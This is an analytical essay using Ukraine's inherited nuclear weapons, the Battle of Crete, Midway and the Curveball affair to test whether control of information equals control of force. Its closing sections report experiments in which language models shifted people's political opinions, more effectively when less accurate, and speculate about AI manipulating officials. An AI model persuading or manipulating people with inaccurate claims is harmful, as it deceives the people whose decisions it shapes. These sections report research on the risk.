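Blocking a launch was harder. President Leonid Kravchuk wanted a "blocking button", but in April 1992 the director of a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance told Ukraine's Defence Council that nobody could add one without Russian consent. Kravchuk instead relied on General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. The two men shared a spoken code, and Mikhtyuk was supposed to ignore a launch order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code. Blair also describes a cruder option, which was to cut communications at Mikhtyuk's headquarters in Vinnytsia. Moscow's orders normally passed through the headquarters, but Moscow could bypass it in an emergency.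 Ukrainian officials told the Americans they were confident that no missile would be launched without Kravchuk's approval, but their confidence rested largely on Mikhtyuk's loyalty, which no crisis ever tested.

Ukraine could never launch the warheads. Launching them required a "nuclear briefcase", which only the Russian president had and which needed a physical key and a six-digit code.

The tactical weapons may have been an exception. In the forum by Pifer and colleagues, Polina Sinovets cites the general who ran Russia's nuclear custody directorate as saying that Russian forces did not have permissive action links on everything until 1993. If the tactical weapons in Ukraine lacked them too, whoever held such a weapon could perhaps have used it. Moscow rushed to bring these weapons home, which suggests that it did not trust the codes to protect them. Kravchuk suspended the shipments in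 February 1992, and Russian officials threatened that the remaining weapons might be destroyed where they were. The shipments soon resumed, by Sinovets's account without the consent of Ukraine's civilian leaders, because the defence ministry was still under heavy Russian influence. A Ukrainian quoted by RFE/RL recalls that soldiers sent letters of concern but followed orders once their superiors said that Ukraine's leadership had agreed. So the weapons Ukraine was most likely to be able to use left first, and they left because soldiers were used to obeying the old chain of command.

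### How long the codes would have held

If Kyiv had obtained valid codes and a way to send them in 1992, it would have needed to do little more than retarget the missiles to become a nuclear power, even with the same warheads in the same silos. If the codes had stayed in Moscow and Ukraine had held twice as many warheads, its position would have been the same, at least for a while, because it couldn't have fired the extra ones either. In the short run, control of the codes mattered more than possession of the warheads, and few cases support the claim that control of violence reduces to control of information as well as this one does.

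Moscow's codes alone were not enough to launch missiles from Ukraine. A launch also required cables in Ukraine to carry the code and men there who would act on it, which is why Kravchuk could hope for a veto.

The codes would also have mattered less over time. Blair notes that engineers design such safeguards to hold off tampering for "only a finite length of time", and that people who keep hold of a weapon can eventually bypass almost any of them. A year later, Blair's *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (1993) estimated that if Ukraine seized the missiles intact, it might have a credible deterrent against Moscow within several months. It might get round the locks quickly, and the only major hurdle left would be to program new targets into the missile computers. Senior Russian officers quoted by TIME during the dispute estimated that Ukraine would need six months to a year to break the codes, and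 thought it was most interested in the bombs and cruise missiles. A column in The Independent from the same period, *A Black Sea spat with doomsday in waiting*, also estimated that it would take months.

These estimates are uncertain, because the Russian officers had an interest in alarming Washington and nobody outside Ukraine knew how hard its engineers were trying, if at all. But the estimates roughly agree, and a country that designed missiles and their guidance systems probably would not have needed decades.

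Blair's figure assumed that Russia would acquiesce. He thought the crisis could turn volatile if Ukraine moved to take full control and Russia resisted with military force. Ukraine would have needed several months without Russian interference to replace the locks. The codes gave Moscow that time to respond, and whether Ukraine could finish the work would have depended on the Russian army.

### Maintenance, money and pressure

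Bypassing the locks would not have kept the warheads working, because the Soviet system sent faulty ones back to plants in Russia. According to a Russian account in Russia in Global Affairs, emergency maintenance had to take place at the manufacturer's site, and the change of control in Ukraine disrupted this arrangement. By November 1993, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says*, faulty warheads were reportedly accumulating in stores that could not safely hold them for long. That September, an incident had raised the temperature in one warehouse so high that Ukraine's prime minister, Leonid Kuchma, asked Moscow for an emergency team.

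Russian officials recognized that this gave them leverage. In a memo he signed in September 1994, Kataev (1994), an official of the military-industrial complex, considered leaving Ukraine to deal with the warheads on its own, "which it will be unable to do", and suggested reviewing the supply of spare parts. Russia also depended on Ukraine, because a Ukrainian factory serviced missiles deployed in Russia. The factory's chief designer proposed trading that work for warhead maintenance.

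Ukraine would have had to replace the warheads as they aged. It mined uranium but could not enrich it, and it had no plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel. Its efforts to change this went no further than a feasibility study. Budjeryn, replying to her critics, says that Ukraine lacked the money to build these plants "although not the know-how". This counts against the claim that control of violence reduces to control of information, since obtaining more secrets would not have given Ukraine the plants it lacked.

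Ukraine was also nearly broke. It had hyperinflation and could stabilise its currency only with large loans from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States had the most say. Washington and Moscow both insisted that Russia should be the only nuclear successor to the Soviet Union. In February 1993 Ukraine's own foreign ministry advised giving the weapons up, because keeping them would violate the international regime against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the deal that Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed in January 1994, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations in return for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States would help pay for the dismantling. That December, in the Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States gave Ukraine assurances about its borders.

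Ukraine had promised in July 1990, before it was independent, to be free of nuclear weapons, so pressure and poverty can't fully explain why it gave up the warheads. One reason for the promise was the Chernobyl disaster. Another was that any nuclear force in Ukraine would remain tied to Russia's by its technology and controls, as the diplomat Volodymyr Vasylenko, who helped to draft the promise, reasoned. "By being a nuclear power we could not attain full independence", he said. Because Moscow held the codes, he saw the weapons as a way for Russia to keep control of Ukraine.

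### Whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, breaking the promises it had made in Budapest. Many people now ask whether the warheads Ukraine gave up were the only thing that would have stopped Russia.

Some reply that Ukraine had no usable deterrent to give up. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, quotes an official US history that says no one denied that the authority to launch remained in Moscow, and concludes that the arsenal could not have served as a deterrent. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads Budjeryn's book as proof that a Ukrainian deterrent "was never an option". But The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* argues that records from archives in several countries flatly contradict the idea that Ukraine was technically incapable of operating the weapons.

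Both camps have reasonable arguments because they are considering different dates. On any given day in 1992 or 1993, Ukraine could not have fired its missiles. With a year of undisturbed work, it probably could have fired something. To have a reliable arsenal in 2022, it would have needed new plants, a great deal of money and about thirty years without Russia or the West stopping it. Ukraine's lack of launch authority is weak evidence about what its engineers might have managed by 1994.

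A country can also deter an enemy with a weapon it can't yet fire. Yuri Kostenko, who led the pro-nuclear group in Ukraine's parliament, believed that the strategic weapons made the country safer even though they were not operational. He may have had a point. In 1992 Russian officers could be sure that Ukraine couldn't launch, but by their own estimate they would have been much less sure a year later. But bluffing during that year would have been dangerous, because it would have given Moscow a reason to strike before Ukraine could bypass the locks.

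Imagining that Ukraine still had nuclear weapons in 2022 means changing much more of its history than the decision to give them up. Budjeryn writes that a Ukraine that had kept part of the arsenal "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". Pifer lists what it would probably have lost in the 1990s, including its partnership with the United States, its ties to NATO and most of its Western aid.

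He also thinks the negotiations could well have ended differently if people in Kyiv had seriously believed in 1993 that Russia might one day invade. Budjeryn found no widespread worry about an invasion. The best-known advocate of a lasting deterrent, a retired general called Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to run it jointly with Russia and seemed more concerned with deterring the United States. A different belief about Russia might therefore have changed what Ukraine did, even with the same warheads and locks. But there may have been no invasion plan to discover, so it isn't clear that anyone could have supplied that belief as information.

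### Know-how or threats

Ukraine was unusual because the weapons were already on its territory when it became an independent state. Most governments without nuclear weapons would have to build them from nothing. If they are held back by a lack of secret knowledge, then control of information does limit who can wield nuclear force.

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, although many others would like them. The writer Samuel Shadrach guessed in 2025 that "the bigger causal factor by far" is that some of the nine threaten governments without them in advance, rather than that those governments lack the technical knowledge and infrastructure. He therefore expected that publishing everything about how to build the weapons would not add many nuclear states.

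The history of the hydrogen bomb supports his view of secrets. In *From classified to commonplace*, the historian Alex Wellerstein describes how the bomb's design, once the most closely guarded technical secret in the United States, became public. Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, worked it out in about two years from public sources and conversations with physicists. The government went to court to block his article but dropped the case, and a magazine printed it in November 1979. No new country acquired the hydrogen bomb during the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This is an imperfect test, because only a state that already has ordinary atomic bombs can use the design, and few states had them.

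Wellerstein's explanation differs from Shadrach's, though. He says that a builder still needs materials, skilled people, experience with simpler bombs and a large nuclear industry. Experience is technical knowledge that nobody can print in a magazine, and the other requirements are plant and labour. On this account, countries without the bomb may be unable to build it because they lack factories, whether or not anyone threatens them.

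The former Soviet republics help to separate these explanations, since Ukraine had many of the factories. In an article in War on the Rocks, Budjeryn and Sinovets argue that Ukraine's scientists and arms industry were a bigger opportunity than the inherited warheads and would have let it take direct control of part of the arsenal. Ukraine gave up the weapons anyway, so they call the availability of technology "far from determinative". Yet threats of attack don't seem to have been the main reason it disarmed. Ukraine's leaders worried more about isolation and money, and few of them wanted a permanent arsenal. Belarus gave up its weapons without coercion. Kazakhstan's president insisted in the spring of 1992 that his country was a nuclear state, but gave way in May on a visit to Washington, where he also hoped to sign an oil deal with Chevron. South Africa also disarmed, dismantling bombs it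 had built itself.

These countries are a poor guide to governments that badly want the bomb. Shadrach's explanation fits such governments better, as the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme suggest. Threats are also hard to measure, because a government that expects an attack may never start a programme, leaving historians nothing to find. The evidence therefore doesn't support "by far", but the record probably understates how much threats matter. Even in Ukraine, the estimate of several months assumed that Russia would not interfere with the work, and no Ukrainian government tested that assumption.

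## The defence of Crete in 1941 by commanders who knew the German plan

Germany invaded the Greek island of Crete from the air on 20 May 1941. General Bernard Freyberg, the New Zealander who commanded the garrison, had known for at least a week roughly how the attack would go, but he still lost the island in twelve days. Unlike Ukraine, which had weapons but lacked the command information to fire them, Freyberg had very good targeting information but not enough of the other things he needed to hold the island.

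### What Freyberg knew

His information came from Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, which was reading German air force radio messages enciphered on Enigma machines. The British called this intelligence Ultra. *The Battle of Crete 1941* (Lenihan, 2016) reprints the messages that the codebreakers sent to Crete. On 6 May they reported that German preparations would probably be complete on 17 May. Parachutists would first seize Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, which had airfields, then aircraft would land more troops, and others would follow by sea. A longer summary on 13 May put the invading force at 30,000 to 35,000 men, about 12,000 of them parachutists and 10,000 coming by ship. The Germans postponed the attack more than once, but on 19 May the codebreakers reported signs that it would come the next day.

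The intelligence Freyberg received gave the right places and sequence for the attack, but many of its numbers were wrong. About 22,000 Germans landed, nearly 14,000 of them in transport aircraft at Maleme, and only two flotillas of small boats set out, each able to carry one battalion. Lenihan points out that the intelligence staff had mixed decrypted German text with their own inferences without marking which was which, so Freyberg could not tell which figures to trust.

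Freyberg had about 42,000 men, nearly twice as many as the attackers, but many could hardly fight. Most had just escaped from the Greek mainland with whatever they could carry. According to *The Loss of Crete*, a chapter of the British official history, they had saved no artillery and no lorries, and signalling equipment was very scarce. The Germans had some 650 combat aircraft. The British flew their last seven fighters out on 19 May, with Freyberg's agreement, because they would have been lost if they had stayed. The nearest British air bases were 300 miles away in Egypt.

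### Maleme

The outcome of the battle depended on the airfield at Maleme. Lieutenant Colonel Leslie Andrew's 22nd Battalion, a little over 600 men, held the airfield and Point 107, the hill overlooking it. The Germans had not located the defenders' positions accurately. *Maleme and 22 Battalion* (Davin, 1953), part of New Zealand's official history, describes how one parachute battalion came down on slopes its planners had assumed were empty. Two New Zealand battalions and some engineers were waiting there, and they killed two-thirds of the parachutists and all their officers. But other Germans landed safely west of the airfield, beyond the dry bed of the Tavronitis river, where Freyberg had no troops. They formed up there and attacked.

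The opening bombardment cut every telephone line between Andrew and his companies. *Maleme, Crete*, a chapter of the battalion's history, says he had only an unreliable radio to reach brigade headquarters, four miles away. He asked for help from the neighbouring 23rd Battalion. According to NZHistory's *Day one*, Brigadier James Hargest refused because he mistakenly believed that it was busy fighting parachutists. Andrew then sent in his only reserve, two tanks and a platoon, and the attack failed. He could not contact his forward companies and feared that the Germans would cut off the rest of the battalion. At about nine that evening he pulled back to a nearby ridge, and by midnight he had withdrawn to the battalions further east.

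Two of his companies were still in place. One, C Company, held the inland side of the airfield until 4.30 in the morning, when its commander accepted that everyone else had gone. During the night a relief company of 114 Maori soldiers had come, by C Company's later estimate, within 200 yards of its headquarters. They heard only German patrols, concluded that the airfield had fallen, and turned back.

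At dawn the Germans found Point 107 empty. General Kurt Student, who was directing the landings from Athens, sent his reserves to Maleme, and transport aircraft began landing there that afternoon under artillery fire. A New Zealand counter-attack early on 22 May reached the edge of the airfield but could not hold it. From then on the Germans brought in men faster than the defenders could kill them. Within days they broke the line further east, and the British decided to evacuate. But the garrisons at Retimo and Heraklion were still secure, according to *Documents Relating to New Zealand's Participation in the Second World War 1939–45*. The Germans took more than 12,000 Commonwealth prisoners.

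### Keegan's argument

The British military historian John Keegan used Crete as a main example in *Intelligence in War* (2003). He rated Freyberg's decrypts among the most complete and timely intelligence any army had ever obtained about its enemy, but Freyberg still lost. In his review of the book, the historian Raymond Carr quotes Keegan's general conclusion that victory is "bought with blood rather than brains". Another reviewer, Horne, says the book's theme is that force, not foreknowledge, counts in war.

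In this form, the argument is too easy to defend, because any defeat of a well-informed army can be blamed on a lack of force, with the defeat itself as the only evidence. A version that evidence could refute would claim that Freyberg would have held Crete with the same decrypts and more force, and that he would still have lost it with the same force even if his information had been better.

It also matters what Keegan means by force. Richter, in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, says the defenders had far more men and the advantage in heavy weapons. He may overstate their advantage in weapons, but they clearly did not lose because they had too few men. They lacked aircraft. Keegan himself gave much of the credit to the "almost mindless courage" of the German soldiers, and the Los Angeles Times' *A fight between spies and might* (2004) notes that he explained other battles by ferocity,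 tenacity and self-sacrifice. These are motives, so they don't show that force decided the battle.

Crete may also be a poorer test of foreknowledge than Keegan supposed, because the decrypts changed little. Lenihan shows that on 26 April, the day before the decrypts identified Crete as the target, Freyberg's predecessor ordered the defence of Maleme, Heraklion and the harbour at Suda Bay, mainly against air attack. The airfields were obvious objectives, and experienced officers on both sides had picked the same ones. Lenihan concludes that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra. Ralph Bennett, who had worked at Bletchley Park, at first thought that only Ultra's warning had brought the defenders so close to success, but he later became more sceptical. If Lenihan is right, Crete mostly shows that information makes little difference when it confirms what a commander already believes.

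### The threat from the sea

Antony Beevor, in his 1991 history of the battle, argued that Freyberg misread the decrypts and worried too much about a landing by sea. The best evidence comes from 21 May, when a message forecast an air landing to attack the town of Canea, and also a landing from small ships if conditions at sea allowed. Freyberg seems to have mistaken the two for a single seaborne attack near Canea. He therefore ordered the 20th Battalion, which was guarding the coast and was supposed to lead the counter-attack on Maleme, to stay where it was until an Australian battalion had replaced it.

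German aircraft bombed the Australians on the road, so they arrived late. Davin's *The Counter-attack at Maleme* recounts that officers on shore meanwhile watched the gun-flashes as the Royal Navy dealt with the German flotilla. They asked for permission to move the 20th Battalion, but their divisional commander refused because of Freyberg's order. The attack began at 3.30 a.m., about four hours late, so it continued into daylight, when the troops were exposed to the German air force. Captain Charles Upham reported afterwards, "With another hour we could have reached the far side of the 'drome".

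Freyberg had the same troops all night, so it looks as if better information would have helped. But his fear of a seaborne landing was reasonable, because the codebreakers had told him to expect 10,000 men by sea, and Churchill was still worrying about such a landing on 25 May. Davin also doubts that a commander responsible for the coast could have assumed that the Navy would find boats in the dark. Even if the attack had retaken the airfield before dawn, the New Zealanders would have had to hold it all day under air attack.

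### A secret too valuable to use

Freyberg's son Paul gave a different explanation in *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to The Spectator answering a review of Beevor's book. By his account, his father understood the decrypts and wanted to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, but General Archibald Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, forbade it. Commanders were not allowed to act on Ultra unless another source confirmed it. If the Germans noticed troops moving to the right places, they might guess that the British were reading Enigma. Wavell is supposed to have written on 13 May that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk the secret.

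Lenihan finds this persuasive, partly because the court of inquiry after the battle mentioned another plan for defending Maleme that nobody had carried out. But Bennett found no sign that the British commander in Greece, who did act on Ultra, had worked under such a ban. According to Davin, a planned move of a Greek regiment to the undefended ground west of Maleme was cancelled for the more ordinary reasons that transport was short and Freyberg thought on 13 May that there was no longer time. The move might also have had a drawback, since the regiment was stationed at Kastelli and destroyed a German detachment that landed there on the first day.

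If the ban was real, the defenders had the right information and could not use it, which doesn't fit either half of Keegan's argument. It does show a weakness in the idea of controlling information, because decrypts are useful only while the enemy keeps using the code, and every visible use of them makes him more likely to change it. The people in London who controlled the decrypts had to consider the rest of the war, while Freyberg had to defend Crete, so they had good reasons to want different things.

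### Whether a message could have saved the airfield

The strongest objection to Keegan is that the defenders had targeting information but lacked command information. Andrew did not know that two of his companies were still fighting, Hargest did not know that the 23rd Battalion was free to help, and the Maori company did not know that friendly troops were a short walk away. Correcting this would not have required more soldiers. The Germans facing them were exhausted and short of ammunition, and Student said after the war that an organised counter-attack that night or the next morning would probably have routed them.

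More senior commanders were no better informed. On 21 May the codebreakers decrypted a German report that Maleme airfield was usable and that the ground west of it was clear. They sent it to Cairo with a note that Freyberg had not been informed. Freyberg also had an Australian listening unit of more than fifty men on the island, which was picking up German reports on the fighting around Maleme, many in plain language, but he had no staff trained to make sense of them. By his own account, Student had good radio contact with most of his troops, although a German history puts the first contact only in the afternoon. Lenihan suggests that Student won partly because he knew better than Freyberg what was happening on the ground, despite being in another country. So although the British knew the German plan, they were probably no better informed than the Germans about how the battle was going.

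German control of the air complicates this, because it caused much of Andrew's ignorance. Bombs had cut the telephone lines, and so many fighters were strafing the ground that a runner might have to take cover a dozen times in a hundred yards. According to 22nd Battalion 2NZEF, Andrew also expected saturation bombing the next morning of the small area he still held. If a runner from C Company had reached him, he might have stayed, or he might still have decided that holding on would only get more men killed.

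I would still give the message a fair chance of saving the airfield for another day.

Working radios for a few companies would also have cost far less than squadrons of fighters, so the margin version of the reduction claim fits the outcome at Maleme on 21 May fairly well. It fits the defence of the whole island less well, because the Germans could have shifted their effort to Heraklion or Retimo, or used their aircraft to cut Crete off from its supplies, and no message to Andrew would have stopped them. With the same decrypts and strong fighter cover, Freyberg could have shot down the slow transports, protected his telephone lines and counter-attacked in daylight. Keegan is therefore probably right that more force would have saved the island. His claim that better information could not have helped is doubtful for the airfield but more plausible for the island.

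### Midway

A year later, decrypts arguably did change the result of a battle. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers worked out that the Japanese navy was going to attack Midway, an American atoll in the Pacific, and roughly when. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his three available aircraft carriers to wait north-east of it. On 4 June their aircraft surprised the Japanese fleet and wrecked three carriers within minutes and a fourth later that day, while the Americans lost one carrier in the battle.

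Without the decrypts, Nimitz's carriers would probably have been somewhere else when the Japanese arrived. Midway was only one of several places Japan might have attacked, so he could not safely have guessed the target, whereas Freyberg's predecessor on Crete had guessed correctly. Nimitz was also free to move his ships, and could move them hundreds of miles in time. His carriers could sink other carriers, while Freyberg had nothing that could stop the German air force.

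Keegan did not accept Midway as a victory for intelligence. Sheppard, in *Book Review*, reports Keegan's view that the battle was very close even with the codes broken, and Carr adds that American industrial power would have won the war regardless. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the decrypts made no difference to the battle. The decrypts allowed the Americans to position their carriers where they had a chance of winning, though the pilots still had to find and hit the enemy.

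Targeting information is worth most to a commander who would otherwise have sent his forces to the wrong place and can still move them. The value of Freyberg's decrypts also depended on whether he had fighters on the island. Some writers have proposed formulas for what information is worth in numbers of soldiers, but no single exchange rate would be right both with the fighters and without them.

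## The false intelligence behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq

Freyberg lost Crete even though his intelligence was largely true. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after telling the world, falsely, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Some of the most alarming details came from a single Iraqi refugee in Germany who had invented his part in the story. If his lies caused the invasion, a man with no soldiers sent the strongest army in the world to war by deceiving the people who commanded it. The claim that control of information is sufficient for control of force would then look much stronger than it does from Crete, where foreknowledge was not enough.

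### From Munich to New York

*The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) recounts that Rafid Ahmed Alwan arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that Iraq had secret plants for making germ weapons. American officials knew him by the code name Curveball. The BND would not let them question him, but it passed its summaries to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), he spoke in English and Arabic, others translated his words into a third language, and American officers then translated that version into English.

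The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) gives the fullest account of what happened next. President George W. Bush had appointed the commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Defense Intelligence Agency sent other US agencies almost 100 of Curveball's reports. They described several mobile production units, at least one of which had supposedly been making germ agents since 1997. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not check who he was. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts, at the CIA's weapons centre, mainly asked whether his story was technically plausible and fitted what they already believed.

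There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. The only American to meet him before the war was a Pentagon specialist on loan to the CIA, who saw him in May 2000. Curveball was hung over and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the route his lorries were supposed to take. CIA analysts speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone studying the images.

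Meanwhile the official wording became more certain. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that they could not confirm whether Iraq had produced biological agents. By October 2001 the weapons centre judged that Iraq "continues to produce" them. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgment, stated with high confidence that Iraq "has" biological weapons. It cited several sources for the mobile plants, but each source other than Curveball had supplied a single report. One of them had come through an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already declared him a fabricator but had failed to withdraw his report, so analysts kept using it.

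Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, says a German official told him over lunch that autumn that Curveball had had a breakdown and might be a fabricator. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later wrote that the German denied having gone that far. At a meeting on 19 December, one of Drumheller's officers argued heatedly with the CIA's lead analyst on Iraqi germ weapons about whether to trust Curveball. An aide to John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, had called the meeting. The aide sided with the analyst and played down the doubts in his written summary. In late January the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify Curveball's reports, and added, "The source himself is problematical."

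Colin Powell, the secretary of state, spent days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful material from his speech to the United Nations, but the Commission found no sign that anyone told him about Curveball. On 5 February 2003 he told the Security Council about an eyewitness and said other sources had corroborated the account. He also showed polished graphics of lorries that Curveball had only roughly sketched, according to the BBC's *Chilcot report*.

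Investigators discredited the story once they could work inside Iraq. Two captured trailers that the CIA had taken for germ factories were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, and he was abroad when the fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed supposedly happened. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and a declassified summary at the National Archives concludes that he had fabricated his access to the project. Fandom's *Rafid Ahmed Alwan* reports that he admitted in a 2011 interview with the Guardian that he had lied.

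### A man without an army

On one reading, Curveball steered the US army. He was certainly important to the claim about germ weapons, and the WMD Commission calls reliance on him the primary reason the agencies got it wrong. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee that without him, one could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile programme and was trying to buy components.

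Curveball's story helped to start the invasion, but he influenced the army without controlling it. Control requires choosing what the army does, and he seems to have wanted a residence permit. The CIA officer who argued against him in December had noticed that he was more forthcoming when he needed help with resettlement, and suspected that he had been "embellishing, a bit". Curveball later said he was shocked to see his story used to justify a war.

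Curveball may not even have made the most damaging claim attributed to him. The Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’* reports that, according to five senior BND officials, he never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else produce them. The Germans had a reason to shift the blame, but Lord Butler's British review reached a related conclusion. As quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, Butler found that the source's intelligence, correctly reported, would not have supported the judgment that Iraq had stocks of recently made agent. Some of the case against Iraq therefore seems to have been added after Curveball gave his account.

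American agencies were also unusually ready to believe him, because they had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the 1991 Gulf War and were determined not to repeat the mistake. When United Nations inspectors spent years looking for mobile plants and found none, the CIA wrote in a memorandum that this was a sign that "they are well hidden". A refugee who truthfully said that Iraq had destroyed its germ weapons by 1992 would probably have had much more trouble convincing anyone.

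### Whether the decision came first

Others argue that Bush and his advisers had already decided to invade, and that officials chose intelligence to fit that decision. If so, the people who commanded the army controlled the information, and the reduction claim is backwards.

The most quoted evidence is an email that a CIA manager sent the day before Powell's speech. The specialist who had met Curveball had written to him that the speech should not rely on Curveball. The manager invited the specialist to talk it over but reminded him that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". He thought the people in charge probably had little interest in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The email shows only what a middle-ranking officer believed, and he told the Senate committee that he had got his idea of the White House's intentions from the Washington Post.

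The history of the CIA's public paper on Iraqi weapons is better evidence. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, points out that a draft existed in July 2002, before anyone had asked for the estimate that the paper was supposed to summarise. According to the Senate committee, a White House committee had asked for the paper in May. Officials later copied in the estimate's main judgments but took out phrases such as "we judge", which turned opinions into statements of fact. The official in charge said he had done this for style, because the paper might appear without a named author and "we" would refer to nobody. That may well be true, but the change still misled readers about how much the agencies knew.

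Both American inquiries looked for political pressure on analysts and found none. The Senate committee also found no such pressure in the vice president's visits to the CIA, and the WMD Commission reports that analysts all denied changing a judgment for political reasons. But neither inquiry could settle whether the decision to invade came before the intelligence. Bush's order did not authorise the Commission to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, and the Senate committee left officials' public statements for a second report, published in 2008.

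People can also adjust to what their superiors want without being ordered to. One senior intelligence officer described to the Commission a general "climate" that came partly from analysts' growing belief that war was inevitable. The Department of Energy's analysts denied any pressure, yet one said the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) wrote that the change in the agencies' judgments during 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views unduly influenced them.

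Curveball's claim about germ-weapons lorries doesn't fit this second reading well. The agencies began to raise their estimate of Iraq's germ weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, because Curveball had started talking. In a statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, McLaughlin says that policy officials added a lot of unreliable material to Powell's speech and that the CIA and Powell's staff spent much of their time removing it. McLaughlin was defending himself, but if he is right, the lorries stayed in the speech because the CIA vouched for them, not because of White House enthusiasm.

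Britain's Iraq Inquiry, led by John Chilcot, partly supports each reading. Fortune (2016) quotes Chilcot's finding that policy rested on flawed intelligence that should have been challenged but was not. He also found that Prime Minister Tony Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. In his foreword to a September 2002 government dossier, Blair called Iraq a serious threat to Britain's national interest. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, this was Blair's own belief and not the view of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which saw a threat mainly to Iraq's neighbours and Iraq's own people. The article concludes that the accusation that Blair lied seems false. He apparently believed bad intelligence and then made it sound stronger than his own advisers had.

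### The same army with different intelligence

If someone had told Powell in January 2003 everything the CIA knew about Curveball, he would presumably have cut the claim about the lorries. He would still have had the claims about chemical weapons and about aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, which were also wrong but did not depend on Curveball. Other major intelligence services also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. The United States would probably have invaded around the same date.

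If Washington and London had known for certain that Iraq had no such weapons, Blair would have had great difficulty getting the war through Parliament, and Bush would have needed a different argument for it. But hardly anyone could have supplied that knowledge. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up weapons, and the Commission thought that doubts would have remained even if a spy had reached one of them. Finding out that Curveball was lying would have been much easier, but that discovery alone had little chance of stopping the war.

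Germany's BND had Curveball himself, the original transcripts and its own doubts, so it controlled this information more completely than anyone else. Yet the German government, which opposed the invasion, could not prevent it. The BND could have publicly disowned its source before Powell spoke, but according to Drumheller, its representative had said that it would deny having any doubts, to avoid embarrassment. A public warning would have humiliated Powell and might have reduced Washington's support abroad, but it would not have removed the troops already gathering in Kuwait.

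This is strong evidence against sufficiency. The lie strengthened the public case for war, but the decision to invade probably did not depend on it. Still, the second reading goes too far if it means that Bush's circle controlled the intelligence. Although they could order an invasion, a little-known CIA aide could keep a serious warning from reaching Powell.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Curveball had to convince a German interviewer before anyone else would listen. An AI system can talk to millions of people at once, so the worry is that it could manipulate decisions on a scale no refugee or spy could match.

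*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest tests so far. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers then compared their opinions, on a 0 to 100 scale, with those of people no model had tried to persuade. A typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points, and the most persuasive set-up by about 16. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little.

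The models were most persuasive when they filled their answers with facts and figures, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. This closely resembles the case of Curveball, whose reports the CIA's analyst defended partly because they were so detailed.

In a Nature paper published the same month, Hause Lin and colleagues tested how well a model could persuade voters about candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a campaign advertisement. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the model moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

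These are large effects for a few minutes of conversation, but they are better evidence about public support for a war than about the decision to start one. Someone who rates an invasion at 30 out of 100 and moves up 10 points still opposes it. The participants also had nothing to lose by changing their minds and no colleague arguing the other side, whereas a president hears from rival advisers for months and will have to answer for the result. Small shifts matter more when a government needs a majority, because moving many voters or legislators slightly can change the result of a vote.

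They may also understate the danger. A real manipulator could work on one official for a year and use stronger models than those of 2025. He could also manufacture corroboration, which Curveball could not do for himself. But better forgeries only help deceive people who check them. In October 2002 American officials received documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. One gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. International inspectors recognised the forgery as soon as they looked. A language model could have got the weekday right, but that would have made no difference to the CIA, which had not properly examined the papers when Bush told Congress in January 2003 that Iraq had sought African uranium.

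### Advice from machines

A second possibility is that officials will rely on AI systems to find out what is going on. *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) argues that systems which rank cases, raise alerts and draft options can shape a decision before anyone knowingly takes it. The argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, but the Curveball affair provides a good example, even without AI. McLaughlin's aide turned a heated argument into a reassuring memorandum. If a ministry used one system to summarise all its intelligence, a fault in that system could remove the same doubt from every briefing. However, a well-designed system might have flagged that a hundred reports came from one man.

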